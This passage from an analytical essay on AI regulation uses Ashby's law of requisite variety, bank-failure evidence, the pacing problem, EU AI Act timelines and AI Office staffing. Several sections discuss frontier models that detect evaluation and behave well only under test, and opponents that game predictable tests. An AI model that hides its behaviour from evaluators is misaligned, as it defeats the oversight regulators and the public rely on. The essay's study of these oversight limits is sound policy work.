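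Another drawback of coarse goals is that feedback can come too late. In Ashby's example, a thermostat in a water-bath responds to a cold flask only after the water has begun to cool. Feedback control of this kind can never be perfect, because the better it holds the temperature, the less information it gets about what is disturbing it. It still works well where harm comes in degrees. An animal, for example, becomes thirsty long before it dies of dehydration, and thirst prompts it to drink. A regulator that measured only the number of AI catastrophes would have no such early warning. It can keep a coarse goal, but it also needs to measure smaller events that come before a catastrophe, such as failed attacks and near misses.

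### Simple rules and bank failures

Banking offers some evidence on whether a coarse rule can work in a complicated industry. Capital rules require a bank to fund part of its assets with money that can absorb losses, mainly shareholders' equity. The international rules of 1988 used five risk weights and ran to 30 pages. By 2010 the rulebook had 616 pages, and a large bank might estimate millions of parameters, partly with its own models, to decide how risky its assets were. Haldane and Madouros (2012), in *The dog and the frisbee*, asked whether the extra detail had helped. Their title refers to a dog catching a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

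Haldane and Madouros, of the Bank of England, studied about 100 banks worldwide that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis that followed, 37 of them failed, either entering resolution (a managed form of bank failure) or needing government intervention. The risk-weighted capital ratio, which adjusts each asset for its estimated risk, did not differ significantly between the banks that failed and those that survived. The leverage ratio, which divides capital by total assets and ignores risk, was on average 1.2 percentage points lower in the failed banks, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. With both measures in the same regression, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

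Their explanation is that a credit model might have only 20 or 30 years of data behind it, barely one crisis cycle, and a complex model fitted to so little data captures accidents of the past rather than lasting patterns. In terms of requisite variety, the risk weights distinguished between banks in many ways, but these distinctions carried little information about which banks would fail. The problem would be worse for an elaborate risk score for AI models, since there have been far fewer AI catastrophes than bank failures to fit it to.

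A second sample gave the opposite result. Among 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggested that small banks' risks may be easier to measure, or that an existing leverage rule may have encouraged American banks to buy riskier assets, which would have shown up only in the risk-weighted ratio. To see whether detail helped even with simple banks, they fitted models to random samples and used them to predict failures among the rest. With a sample of 100 banks, a model with five indicators did worse than any of its indicators alone. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of liquidity.

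Banks may have adapted to the leverage rule, which is the usual objection to simple rules. Once a measure becomes a target, people change their behaviour and the measure stops being informative, an effect often called Goodhart's law. Liberty Street Economics (2020), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a test of this. In the third quarter of 2014, American regulators settled how a new leverage rule would count the largest banks' assets, and the banks had until January 2018 to comply. The researchers compared the 15 banks under the rule with the 18 next largest. They found that the covered banks began to hold riskier securities just as the details became final, more than three years before they had to comply, with no additional shift after the compliance date.

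Haldane and Madouros had anticipated this objection and proposed putting the two ratios on a more equal footing. A bank that swaps safe assets for risky ones leaves its leverage ratio unchanged but worsens its risk-weighted ratio, so gaming both rules is harder than gaming either one alone. A simple rule saves the regulator many judgments, but somebody still has to choose the number, and Haldane and Madouros thought the planned minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent was too low. By their estimate, the largest banks would have needed more than 7 percent to avoid failing in the crisis.

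This evidence supports simple detectors more than simple responses. Haldane and Madouros showed that a crude measure identified weak banks in one crisis, when most large banks were not adjusting their behavior to it. They did not show that a leverage limit would have kept those banks from failing.

### An opponent who chooses

Storms and accidents happen by chance, but people can study a regulator's methods and choose disturbances it can't handle, and some AI models may do the same. The entropy form of Ashby's law weights each disturbance by how often it occurs. A disturbance with a one-in-a-million chance adds about 0.00002 bits to the total, so a regulator with limited resources can sensibly ignore it unless the damage would be enormous. But the disturbance's past frequency is irrelevant if an opponent can cause it at will. A regulator that can handle 63 of 64 equally likely disturbances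 fails less than 2 percent of the time when they occur at random, but it fails every time against an opponent who knows which one it can't handle and can cause it.

A regulator that has to guard against the worst case should therefore count the possible disturbances without weighting them by probability. In Ashby's game, the regulator has the advantage of moving second, after it has seen the disturbance. Public rules usually reverse this order. The regulator publishes a rule or a test, and the firm reads it before deciding what to do, as the American banks apparently did in 2014.

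The three dangerous models in the table illustrate the effect of the reversal. Suppose the regulator can prepare only one targeted response, before it knows the danger. If the danger arises by chance, with equal odds, the response is right a third of the time. If an opponent knows which response the regulator has prepared, the opponent can choose a different danger, and the response is never right. The regulator can get back to a third, whatever the opponent does, by choosing its response at random and keeping the choice secret. Random choice doesn't help against accidents, but it does help against someone trying to exploit a predictable rule. American bank supervisors used the idea in the nineteenth century. Haldane and Madouros note that "call reports" got their name because supervisors called for them on surprise dates, to stop banks tidying up their accounts beforehand.

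A test that separates dangerous from harmless models when nobody is trying to pass it may reveal nothing about a model that behaves well only during tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six existing arrangements, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to voluntary commitments by frontier developers. The sentencing software predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers did, and only trade secrecy hid its workings, so forced disclosure would have solved much of the problem. Rost argues that disclosure achieves much less with frontier models, which can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost presents this pattern as a hypothesis. In this small sample, the arrangements for the most capable systems also tend to have the weakest institutions, so the models' abilities may not be the cause of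 the difference.

A regulator should not treat every developer as a full opponent. A company has reasons to hide an embarrassing test result or look for a cheaper way to comply, but it does not want to cause the worst possible disaster. Assuming the worst case is appropriate for attackers and for any report or test that somebody has a reason to distort. Probabilities are a better guide for ordinary accidents, because a regulator that prepared equally for every imaginable accident would soon have no resources left for the likely ones.

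### Strong and careful uses of the law

Some recent writing on AI treats the law as a proof that human oversight cannot work. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, discuss companies that run large numbers of AI agents. They argue that the agents' range of behaviour multiplies as a company adds agents and tools, while a human overseer's capacity stays the same, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". Writing A for the agents' behaviour and S for the supervisor's, their condition for adequate oversight is:

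H(S) ≥ H(A) − H(A|S)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents and the supervisor, which can never exceed the entropy of either. The condition therefore holds for any A and S, so it cannot show that a supervisor is inadequate. For example, a sleeping supervisor has zero entropy and shares no information with the agents, so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true.

Telukunta and colleagues add a second condition, that human variety multiplied by the gain from aids such as automated triage must at least equal the variety of the agents. A company can fail this one. But it leaves out buffering and single responses that work against many disturbances, although their recommended controls include switches that shut down a whole fleet of agents. They define the relevant behaviour as the part that needs regulating, but they argue that it outgrows human capacity by counting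 agents, tools and channels, which measures what agents can do. People may well be unable to keep up with thousands of agents, but testing that requires observing them at work.

In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) makes the more modest claim that a periodic audit alone is the wrong kind of oversight for agents, because it acts once while agents keep producing new behaviour. Janssen calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof". Janssen also says that a legal condition can work as an essential variable only if someone can measure it, a channel carries the measurement to a decision rule, and the decision leads to an intervention.

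Janssen's main example is a company in which one agent may read confidential documents about a deal and another may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted, and the law is broken only if information passes from the first agent to the second. A log of every action, even a tamper-proof one, does not show whether this happened, and keeping more logs of the same kind would not help. The log has to record what kind of information each agent handled and where it came from.

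*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that is even more useful for public bodies. Intrinsic variety is what a system can do, and effective variety is what it will actually do. A heater powerful enough for a blizzard has less effective variety if someone has set it never to run at full power. Chin and colleagues hold that Ashby's law is about effective variety. They also count timing as part of variety, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year cannot control a room however strong its heater is.

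On this view, a legal power to halt a release adds little to a regulator's variety if officials would never dare to use it. A regulator that can only send a warning letter or order a halt may in practice be limited to sending the letter. The drawbacks that make a general halt unattractive also make the threat of one less believable.

### The mismatches that can matter

A difference between a regulator and a developer matters if removing it would change how well some danger is controlled. A developer's larger sales force doesn't matter in this sense, and neither does a larger headcount by itself. The 36 people in the European Commission's unit might be enough if they could recognise the few dangerous models among many harmless ones, while even 3,600 people without that ability might be too few.

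Speed matters where a developer can release a model, or make a harmful change to one, before anyone can respond. A slow regulator may still do well against harms that build up over years. Expertise matters where officials cannot interpret a test or tell when a developer's account of it is misleading. Gaps in information are most serious where the only party that knows a fact has a reason to conceal it, because the regulator then cannot assume that reports are missing at random. A regulator's capacity to act is best measured by the number of responses its officials would actually use, especially those stronger than a letter but short of a halt.

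These gaps may deprive the public of useful models rather than cause disasters. A regulator that cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones may still prevent catastrophes by holding back both.

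## The mismatch in speed

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the lag of law and regulation behind technological change. The term owes much to Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, he described the problem as the point where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) gathers arguments that the problem exists in fields from nanotechnology to robotics.

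The mismatch arises partly because legislators write rules for current technology. In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland observed that rules often address "a snapshot of a technology". In 1958, for example, when carcinogens seemed rare, an American law banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later found that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. But the courts would not let agencies exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

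The institutions are also slow. American agencies have to produce much more analysis to support a new rule than they once did, although scholars dispute how much this has slowed them. In 2001 an appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier, and remarked that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry.

### Too early, then too late

David Collingridge described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). The blog Technology Liberation Front quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, the technology has become part of the economy and is expensive to change.

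Suppose that early in a technology's life a regulator has 64 usable responses but only 1 bit of information about where the danger lies. Ten years later it has 6 bits of information but only two responses that the economy could bear. The mutual information between disturbance and response, I(D;R), is at most 1 bit both times. The regulator would do best at some point in between, but a slow regulator may still be drafting its rule when that point passes.

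In his blog post, Adam Thierer treats the dilemma as the pacing problem plus an argument for early control. He complains that people who call for early control rarely explain what it would involve. That is true of many such calls, but Collingridge instead wanted societies to prefer technologies that they could still correct after making a mistake.

### The AI Act, lag by lag

A regulatory loop can lose time at five stages: noticing a change, deciding that it calls for a rule, drafting the rule, phasing it in and enforcing it. The EU's AI Act has now gone through all five for general-purpose models.

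The models improved in the meantime. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines scores from many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

| Date | Step in the AI Act | Highest-scoring model then available | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | | |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text | GPT-4 | 126 |
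| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | o3-pro | 148 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| December 2027 | The first postponed high-risk duties begin | | |
| August 2028 | The remaining high-risk duties begin | | |

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It did not define general-purpose AI, as Tekla Emborg pointed out in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal. The member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by the Parliament's research service. Negotiators were still arguing about frontier models in the last weeks before the deal. Noticing, deciding and drafting took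 39 months in all.

Another 24 months passed between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement, and the technology advanced most in this period. The top score rose by less than 4 points between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the Act's entry into force, then by 32 points before enforcement began. Thirteen models in turn set a new record during those 24 months, eight of them in the year when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

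Enforcement is also delayed in two other ways. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. For o3-pro, released in June 2025, that deadline falls more than two years after release, when few people may still be using it. The EU AI Office also prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if these don't settle its concerns. No timetable sets how long a dialogue may last.

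The pace has also increased. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates, using data from 1 September 2026, that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. If the trend has held, the top score in early December 2026 is about 169.

Regulators also have less time to study any one leading model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year and that no model since has led for as long. In the first half of 2026, successive record holders led for 28, 49 and 47 days. Claude Fable 5 was still ahead after 84 days when Epoch AI collected its data.

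The high-risk duties cover AI systems used for tasks such as screening job applicants or diagnosing patients. The first group of duties was due to begin in August 2026 and the second a year later. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, that delayed the first group by 16 months and the second by 12. At the current rate, frontier models gain about 19 points on the index in 16 months, nearly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

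That comparison overstates the harm in this case. The high-risk rules apply to uses, and an unfair hiring tool does much the same damage whichever model it runs on. The amendment did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which depend far more on what the newest model can do.

### Slow instruments

Even specialists who do little else take time to notice new AI capabilities. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put this length at about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR (2026) reported in January that the length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, it would grow almost sevenfold during a one-year phase-in.

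METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and often more. In May 2026 it warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models could not do. Its page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models it had not measured. Early figures can also be wrong. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours and then corrected this to about 12.

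A new AI capability can have large effects within a single quarter. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and that partner organisations were already using it to find and fix them. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, by Epoch AI's count, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. A regulator whose understanding of computer security dated from March would have been badly out of date by July.

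### What delay does to information

Old information is of little use to a regulator because the chance that it is still true shrinks every quarter. If, for example, each fact a regulator relies on has an 80 percent chance of remaining true through each quarter, the chance that it is still true after n quarters is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 7 percent after three years.

The loss is easier to compare with the earlier examples in bits. Take a regulator that faces 64 equally likely disturbances, has 64 responses and receives perfect reports. With fresh reports it has full control. If the disturbance has changed since the report, let it be equally likely to be any of the other 63, and ignore the small chance that it has changed back. Writing s for the probability that the report still holds, the information it carries is:

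I = log₂ 64 − H(s) − (1 − s) log₂ 63

H(s) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the report still holds. The last term is the further uncertainty about the current disturbance if the report no longer holds.

| Age of the report | Chance it is still right | Information it carries | Outcomes at least as uncertain as a choice among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 100% | 6 bits | 1 |
| One quarter | 80% | 4.1 bits | 4 |
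| One year | 41% | 1.5 bits | 23 |
| Two years | 17% | 0.4 bits | 49 |
| Three years | 7% | 0.07 bits | 61 |

The regulator has all 64 responses in every row. With three-year-old reports, it does hardly better than a regulator with no reports, whose outcomes would be as uncertain as a choice among 64. Delay therefore reduces the variety a regulator can use, even when it keeps all its powers.

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and real facts go out of date at very different rates. A fact with a 0.99 probability of remaining true each quarter has an 89 percent chance of still being true after three years. Companies' reluctance to publish embarrassing test results is probably this stable, while the list of tricks that get past a model's safeguards may change within weeks. Legislators can take years over a statute if it depends on facts that change slowly and leaves the rest to a quicker instrument.

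Forecasting recovers some of the loss because technical change is not random. Epoch AI's trend puts the top score in early December 2026 between 165 and 175, a range narrow enough to plan around. But a regulator needs to know about particular dangers, which an overall score doesn't reveal. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) that a model's average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, while specific abilities can appear suddenly. Their example is OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25 percent of the problems in a hard mathematics test where earlier models had solved 2 percent.

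### Rules that can change faster

Soft law is the quickest of the instruments meant to shorten the loop. It includes guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and other measures that courts cannot directly enforce. Marchant defends it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no nanotechnology-specific law when he wrote.

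Soft law works best when somebody outside the programme can punish a breach. Leading journals, for instance, publish stem cell research only if the scientists followed agreed standards. Few AI programmes have this kind of outside enforcement. Marchant and a colleague compiled 634 of them and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met. Marchant also concedes that companies have less reason to follow a guideline that cuts their profits, and the most expensive safety measures do cut profits.

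Delegation lets a faster body set the details of a law while keeping them legally binding. Under the EU treaties, legislators can let the Commission amend non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Emborg thought broad delegation would help the AI Act keep up but would somewhat weaken democratic legitimacy, since elected bodies would no longer have to approve each change.

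Delegation under the Act moved the drafting lag to other organisations without removing it. The Act's high-risk duties rely on technical standards from European standards bodies, which fell behind schedule. The missing standards were among the Commission's main reasons for proposing the postponement.

A code of practice lets a regulator turn a broad legal duty into working instructions, and revise them later, without a new law. Companies usually help write the code because they know the technology best, but this also gives them a chance to weaken it. Signing is typically voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the duty by other means, and the regulator then has to judge each alternative separately, which takes time.

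Sunset clauses end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, and review clauses require someone to reconsider it. In 2002 the US President's Council on Bioethics recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning for medical research instead of a permanent ban, so that neither side could simply rely on the status quo. But if legislators deadlock, a sunset clause removes the rule even if most of them would have kept some version of it. California decided in 1990 to require carmakers to sell zero-emission cars from 1998, with a review every two years. The reviews let officials adjust to what proved feasible, but they also led to repeated delays, and carmakers had good reason to argue for further delays.

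Adaptive regulation makes such revision continuous. The regulator sets a goal, watches the results and adjusts the rules as evidence comes in, much as ecologists manage a fishery. Kolt and colleagues recommend it for AI. They found mechanisms for change in four prominent frameworks, from the EU, China and the United States, but none specified what information should trigger a change. They say this is not necessarily a defect, since nobody can list every contingency in advance. But monitoring doesn't shorten the deciding lag if regulators haven't agreed which results call for action. Making rules easy to change also makes them easy to abolish. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, one of the four frameworks, lasted 15 months before President Trump revoked it.

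### The case for waiting

Some writers doubt that the lag is a fault. In 1967 Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote that it was not the law's role to keep up fully with science. Slow legal change helps people plan, and legal decisions made too early can rest on mistaken facts. For example, American judges and juries had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before researchers had produced adequate data.

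In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) bases this view on the financial concept of a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. The option has value because the investor may learn something before deciding. A regulator that has not yet used its authority has a similar option, and uses it up by acting now.

An example with invented figures shows when waiting is better than acting now. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and a rule adopted today would bring a net benefit of €4 billion if it is real and a net cost of €3 billion if it is not. The expected value of adopting the rule today is then €0.5 billion. Suppose also that waiting a year would settle the question, but a real danger would do €1 billion of damage in that time. The regulator would then adopt the rule only if the danger was real, for a net benefit of €3 billion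 after subtracting the damage. Since the chance of this is one half, waiting has an expected value of €1.5 billion. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the year's damage would be less than €3 billion.

The result changes if the regulator can undo the rule. If it could repeal a mistaken rule after a year, at a total cost of €1 billion instead of €3 billion, acting now would also be worth €1.5 billion. This is a good argument for sunset clauses. If the regulator learned nothing during the year, waiting would only add to the damage.

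The dispute is therefore mostly about what happens during the wait. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken over time, as with border closures in a pandemic, which do the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is. In response to worries about existential risk, Rinehart argues that detection matters more than prevention. But detection helps only if a response is still possible, and it may come too late if thieves have already copied a model or its developer has published it.

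The EU's postponement is a poor example of how to use delay well. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the changes are more cosmetic than real, and that Brussels has merely gained time. Besides moving dates, the amendment simplified obligations for smaller organisations and widened the bans on harmful uses, as Philip Haynes notes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. But the new deadlines are fixed, and they will arrive even if no one has learned by then which duties are worth having.

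Another argument for patience is that existing law already covers many of the harms. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared a special law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse". Courts handle disputes over horse sales and injuries from kicks under general contract and negligence rules, so he saw no need for a separate body of horse law. Rinehart makes a similar point about AI, counting more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level, in addition to general powers to protect consumers and recall products.

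Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, reply that general principles are no longer enough, because AI systems are opaque, behave in ways their makers did not plan, and pose risks to whole institutions. Some of their evidence is weak. For example, they cite a McDonald's ordering tool that could not understand customers, which the company had good reason to fix without a new law.

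They also present ChatGPT as an example of the pacing problem, yet part of the story supports Easterbrook. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service about four months after its release, using privacy law that predated it, and within weeks OpenAI made changes to get back into the country. The authority could move that fast because the problem was easy to notice and the rules had already been decided and drafted. It could not have used the same law against a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

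## The mismatch in expertise, staff and information

To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a regulator needs specialists with access to the model and to what its developer has already learned about it. A regulator that hires more people may still lack the right skills or information. The EU AI Office is a good place to measure these shortages because it has legal powers over the main developers and because officials, journalists and campaigners regularly count its staff.

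### Counting the staff

The published figures seem to contradict one another, but most of them count different groups of people:

| Date | Number | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | more than 140 | Staff expected in the whole Office when it opened |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | Staff of the whole Office |
| Earlier in 2026 | more than 140 | Staff of the whole Office |
| Earlier in 2026 | more than 40 | The AI safety unit |
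| July 2026 | 36 | The unit that evaluates advanced models |
| Mid-2026 | 71 | The safety unit and the compliance unit together |
| From August 2026 | 38 more | New staff to monitor AI companies |
| During 2027 | about 40 more | New posts in the safety and compliance units |

The Commission announced that the Office would have over 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). More than a year later, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* still put the number at "more than 125". The Office had passed 140 by the time Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered a parliamentary question in 2026. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, Virkkunen said that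 over 40 of them were in the safety unit and that most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The rest of the Office includes lawyers, administrators and people who promote European AI, so the total overstates how many people oversee frontier models.

The Next Web counted slightly fewer people in the unit in July. The New York Times put it at about 40 in September, according to Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Departures, empty posts or a different way of counting contractors could explain the gap, which is unimportant. The separate unit for regulation and compliance must have roughly 35 people, since Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 across the two units.

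The 38 additional staff reported in ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) will probably do a different job from the 36. The Digital Omnibus gave the Office the new task of supervising AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, along with AI built into very large online platforms. A Council of the EU document records that the Commission wanted 53 full-time posts for this task and could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, which leaves 38. If that is where the number comes from, most of the new staff will supervise products, and the team that tests frontier models will grow by much less than 38. Some of the 40 posts planned for 2027 may also be among these 38, so adding both figures to the 71 could count people twice.

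The same document gives a rare estimate of how many posts pooling expertise can save. The Commission calculated that national authorities would have needed 117 posts in total to do the work for which it requested 53. Each authority would have had to hire its own specialists, even if it had few cases for them.

Critics want a much larger staff. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone. An article in European Business Review made the same demand and compared the two units with the team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission had promised to expand that team to 200. The two units have 71 people, about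 a third of what Voss asked for. Even if all 40 posts planned for 2027 are new, the total would be 111.

### Money, pay and hiring

Transformer put the Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which the UK AI Security Institute began. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3 percent would cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion, which implies a yearly turnover above €300 billion. At that rate, Alphabet takes in the equivalent of the Office's funding in less than an hour and a half. Most of its turnover is unrelated to frontier AI, but a company of that size can afford more lawyers and engineers for a single dispute than the Office has staff.

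Job postings at the Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The EU can afford the total wage bill, since 160 people earning $120,000 each would cost about $19 million a year, but its rigid pay scales make it hard to offer a few scarce specialists several times what their colleagues earn. The UK institute has been able to pay more than normal civil service rates.

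Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Senior posts have taken far longer to fill. The Office had no head of AI safety from June 2024 until December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). In that time the best models gained at least 20 points on Epoch AI's index. Applications for a scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and a year later the Office still didn't have one. By mid-2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor.

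The Commission also hires only EU citizens and faces some political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. The UK institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. However, it depends on what Tech Policy Press calls the "voluntary goodwill" of developers. The AI Office has powers that the UK institute lacks, but fewer people who could interpret the information it might obtain with them.

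Regulators in older industries are larger. In the mid-2020s the European Medicines Agency and the EU Aviation Safety Agency each had roughly 800 to 1,000 staff, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had about 5,000. They can also attract candidates for AI work. Hundreds of people applied for two senior AI jobs at the Financial Conduct Authority, according to EconoTimes' *FCA Official Says Hundreds Applied for Senior AI Roles as Oversight Grows* (2026), though the number of applicants doesn't show how many of them could have tested a frontier model.

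### Discussing the work and doing it

The sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as training a language model. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work fluently with specialists without being able to do it. People acquire it by spending a long time with them. Collins spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In one experiment, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to pick out the physicist. Most could not decide, and the others chose Collins.

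This helps regulators, because much of oversight consists of asking the right questions. An official can question an aircraft designer usefully without being able to design an aircraft. Suppose an AI developer reports that its model completed 5 percent of a set of hacking tasks. An official with interactional expertise would ask how many attempts the model had, which software tools it could use, and whether its training to refuse such requests had lowered the score, but would rely on the developer for the answers. Someone with contributory expertise could remove the refusals, give the model better tools and run the tasks again. If the score rose to 30 percent, the regulator would learn that the first figure mostly reflected how the developer ran the test.

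Interactional expertise may become less useful as frontier AI advances, because it depends on conversation with specialists who are free to talk, and the companies keep much of their newest research secret. An official who learned the field from published papers and former employees has out-of-date knowledge of it.

Regulators can't settle some claims by questioning people. Rost argues that all oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate the system independently. American regulators of medical devices still largely meet this condition. By early 2025 they had authorised more than 1,250 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI, and most were narrow systems whose performance the reviewers could assess. Rost thinks even full access to the weights and training logs does not solve the problem for frontier models that behave differently when tested. Regulators would therefore need contributory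 expertise, but it would not be enough.

The developers' own staff may eventually face a version of this difficulty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. If AI systems come to do most of the research as well, people at the company may be able to discuss the work but not do it, and a regulator who questioned them would get second-hand knowledge.

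A regulator needs a few people with the contributory expertise to do each kind of test it relies on, and many more who can understand the results and turn them into legal decisions. Outsiders can fill some gaps. For example, the AI Office can appoint members of a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to evaluate a model. But Christoph describes the pool of outsiders qualified to assess frontier models as even thinner than the Office's own small unit.

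### What only the developer knows

Even a regulator with excellent testers can't test a model it doesn't know about. Once a developer releases a model, users, researchers, journalists and competitors find faults in it, whatever the developer discloses. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that these outsiders can't do this for a model used only inside the company, so the company becomes the regulator's only source of information about it.

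Testing the public version of a model doesn't fill this gap. Developers often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions trained to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a public chatbot can do. The internal model's abilities can change from week to week as engineers keep training it and connect it to new tools. Each change may be too small to report, even if the changes together make the model much more dangerous.

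Regulators also know less than developers about training data. Developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU have to publish a summary of the data they used, but they normally don't share the data itself. This matters for safety testing as well as copyright. If the questions in a safety test were in the training data, the score may reflect memory more than ability, and a summary is unlikely to reveal whether they were.

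Regulators also tend to receive summaries of safety results rather than the full results. Kwon and Casper found that California's and New York's laws require large developers to send summaries of the risks from internal use, without the underlying test data. Under the EU's code of practice, the detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly get a high-level description of its safety procedures.

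A summary can leave out most of the information in a set of results. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests, each with an even chance of passing. The full results carry 10 bits of information, but if the developer reports only whether the overall risk is acceptable, that summary carries at most 1 bit. If the developer would write "acceptable" whatever the results were, the summary carries no information. A regulator therefore gains more from being able to check a summary than from getting a longer one.

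Full test results would still leave out some of the developer's choices. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety also depends on what a company means by "safe", what it accepts as a conclusive evaluation, and when it decides to stop testing. Developers do not have to disclose these as decisions, so an official who sees that a model passed its tests may never learn that the company considered and rejected a harder one.

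Regulators in some other industries can get information about a product before it reaches the market. Kwon and Casper note that American drug companies submit detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing, and that nuclear inspectors work inside power plants with access to live monitoring data. These regulators can see a danger while it is still inside the company, whereas a frontier developer's regulator usually knows least at that stage.

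### Facts a regulator needs before the law applies

A regulator normally establishes that a firm comes under its authority, then demands information, judges whether the firm complies, and enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that with internal models, this process can fail at the first step. Whether a law applies may depend on how much computation a company used, what its model can do and how its staff use it. The regulator may have no power to demand these facts until it has shown that the law applies.

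The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights from any developer the bill covers. But the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill bans deployment without compliance, but the ban would apply only when a model left the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful internal model for years without detection, unless an employee spoke up. New York requires large frontier developers to register, which reveals which companies its law covers but not which models they have.

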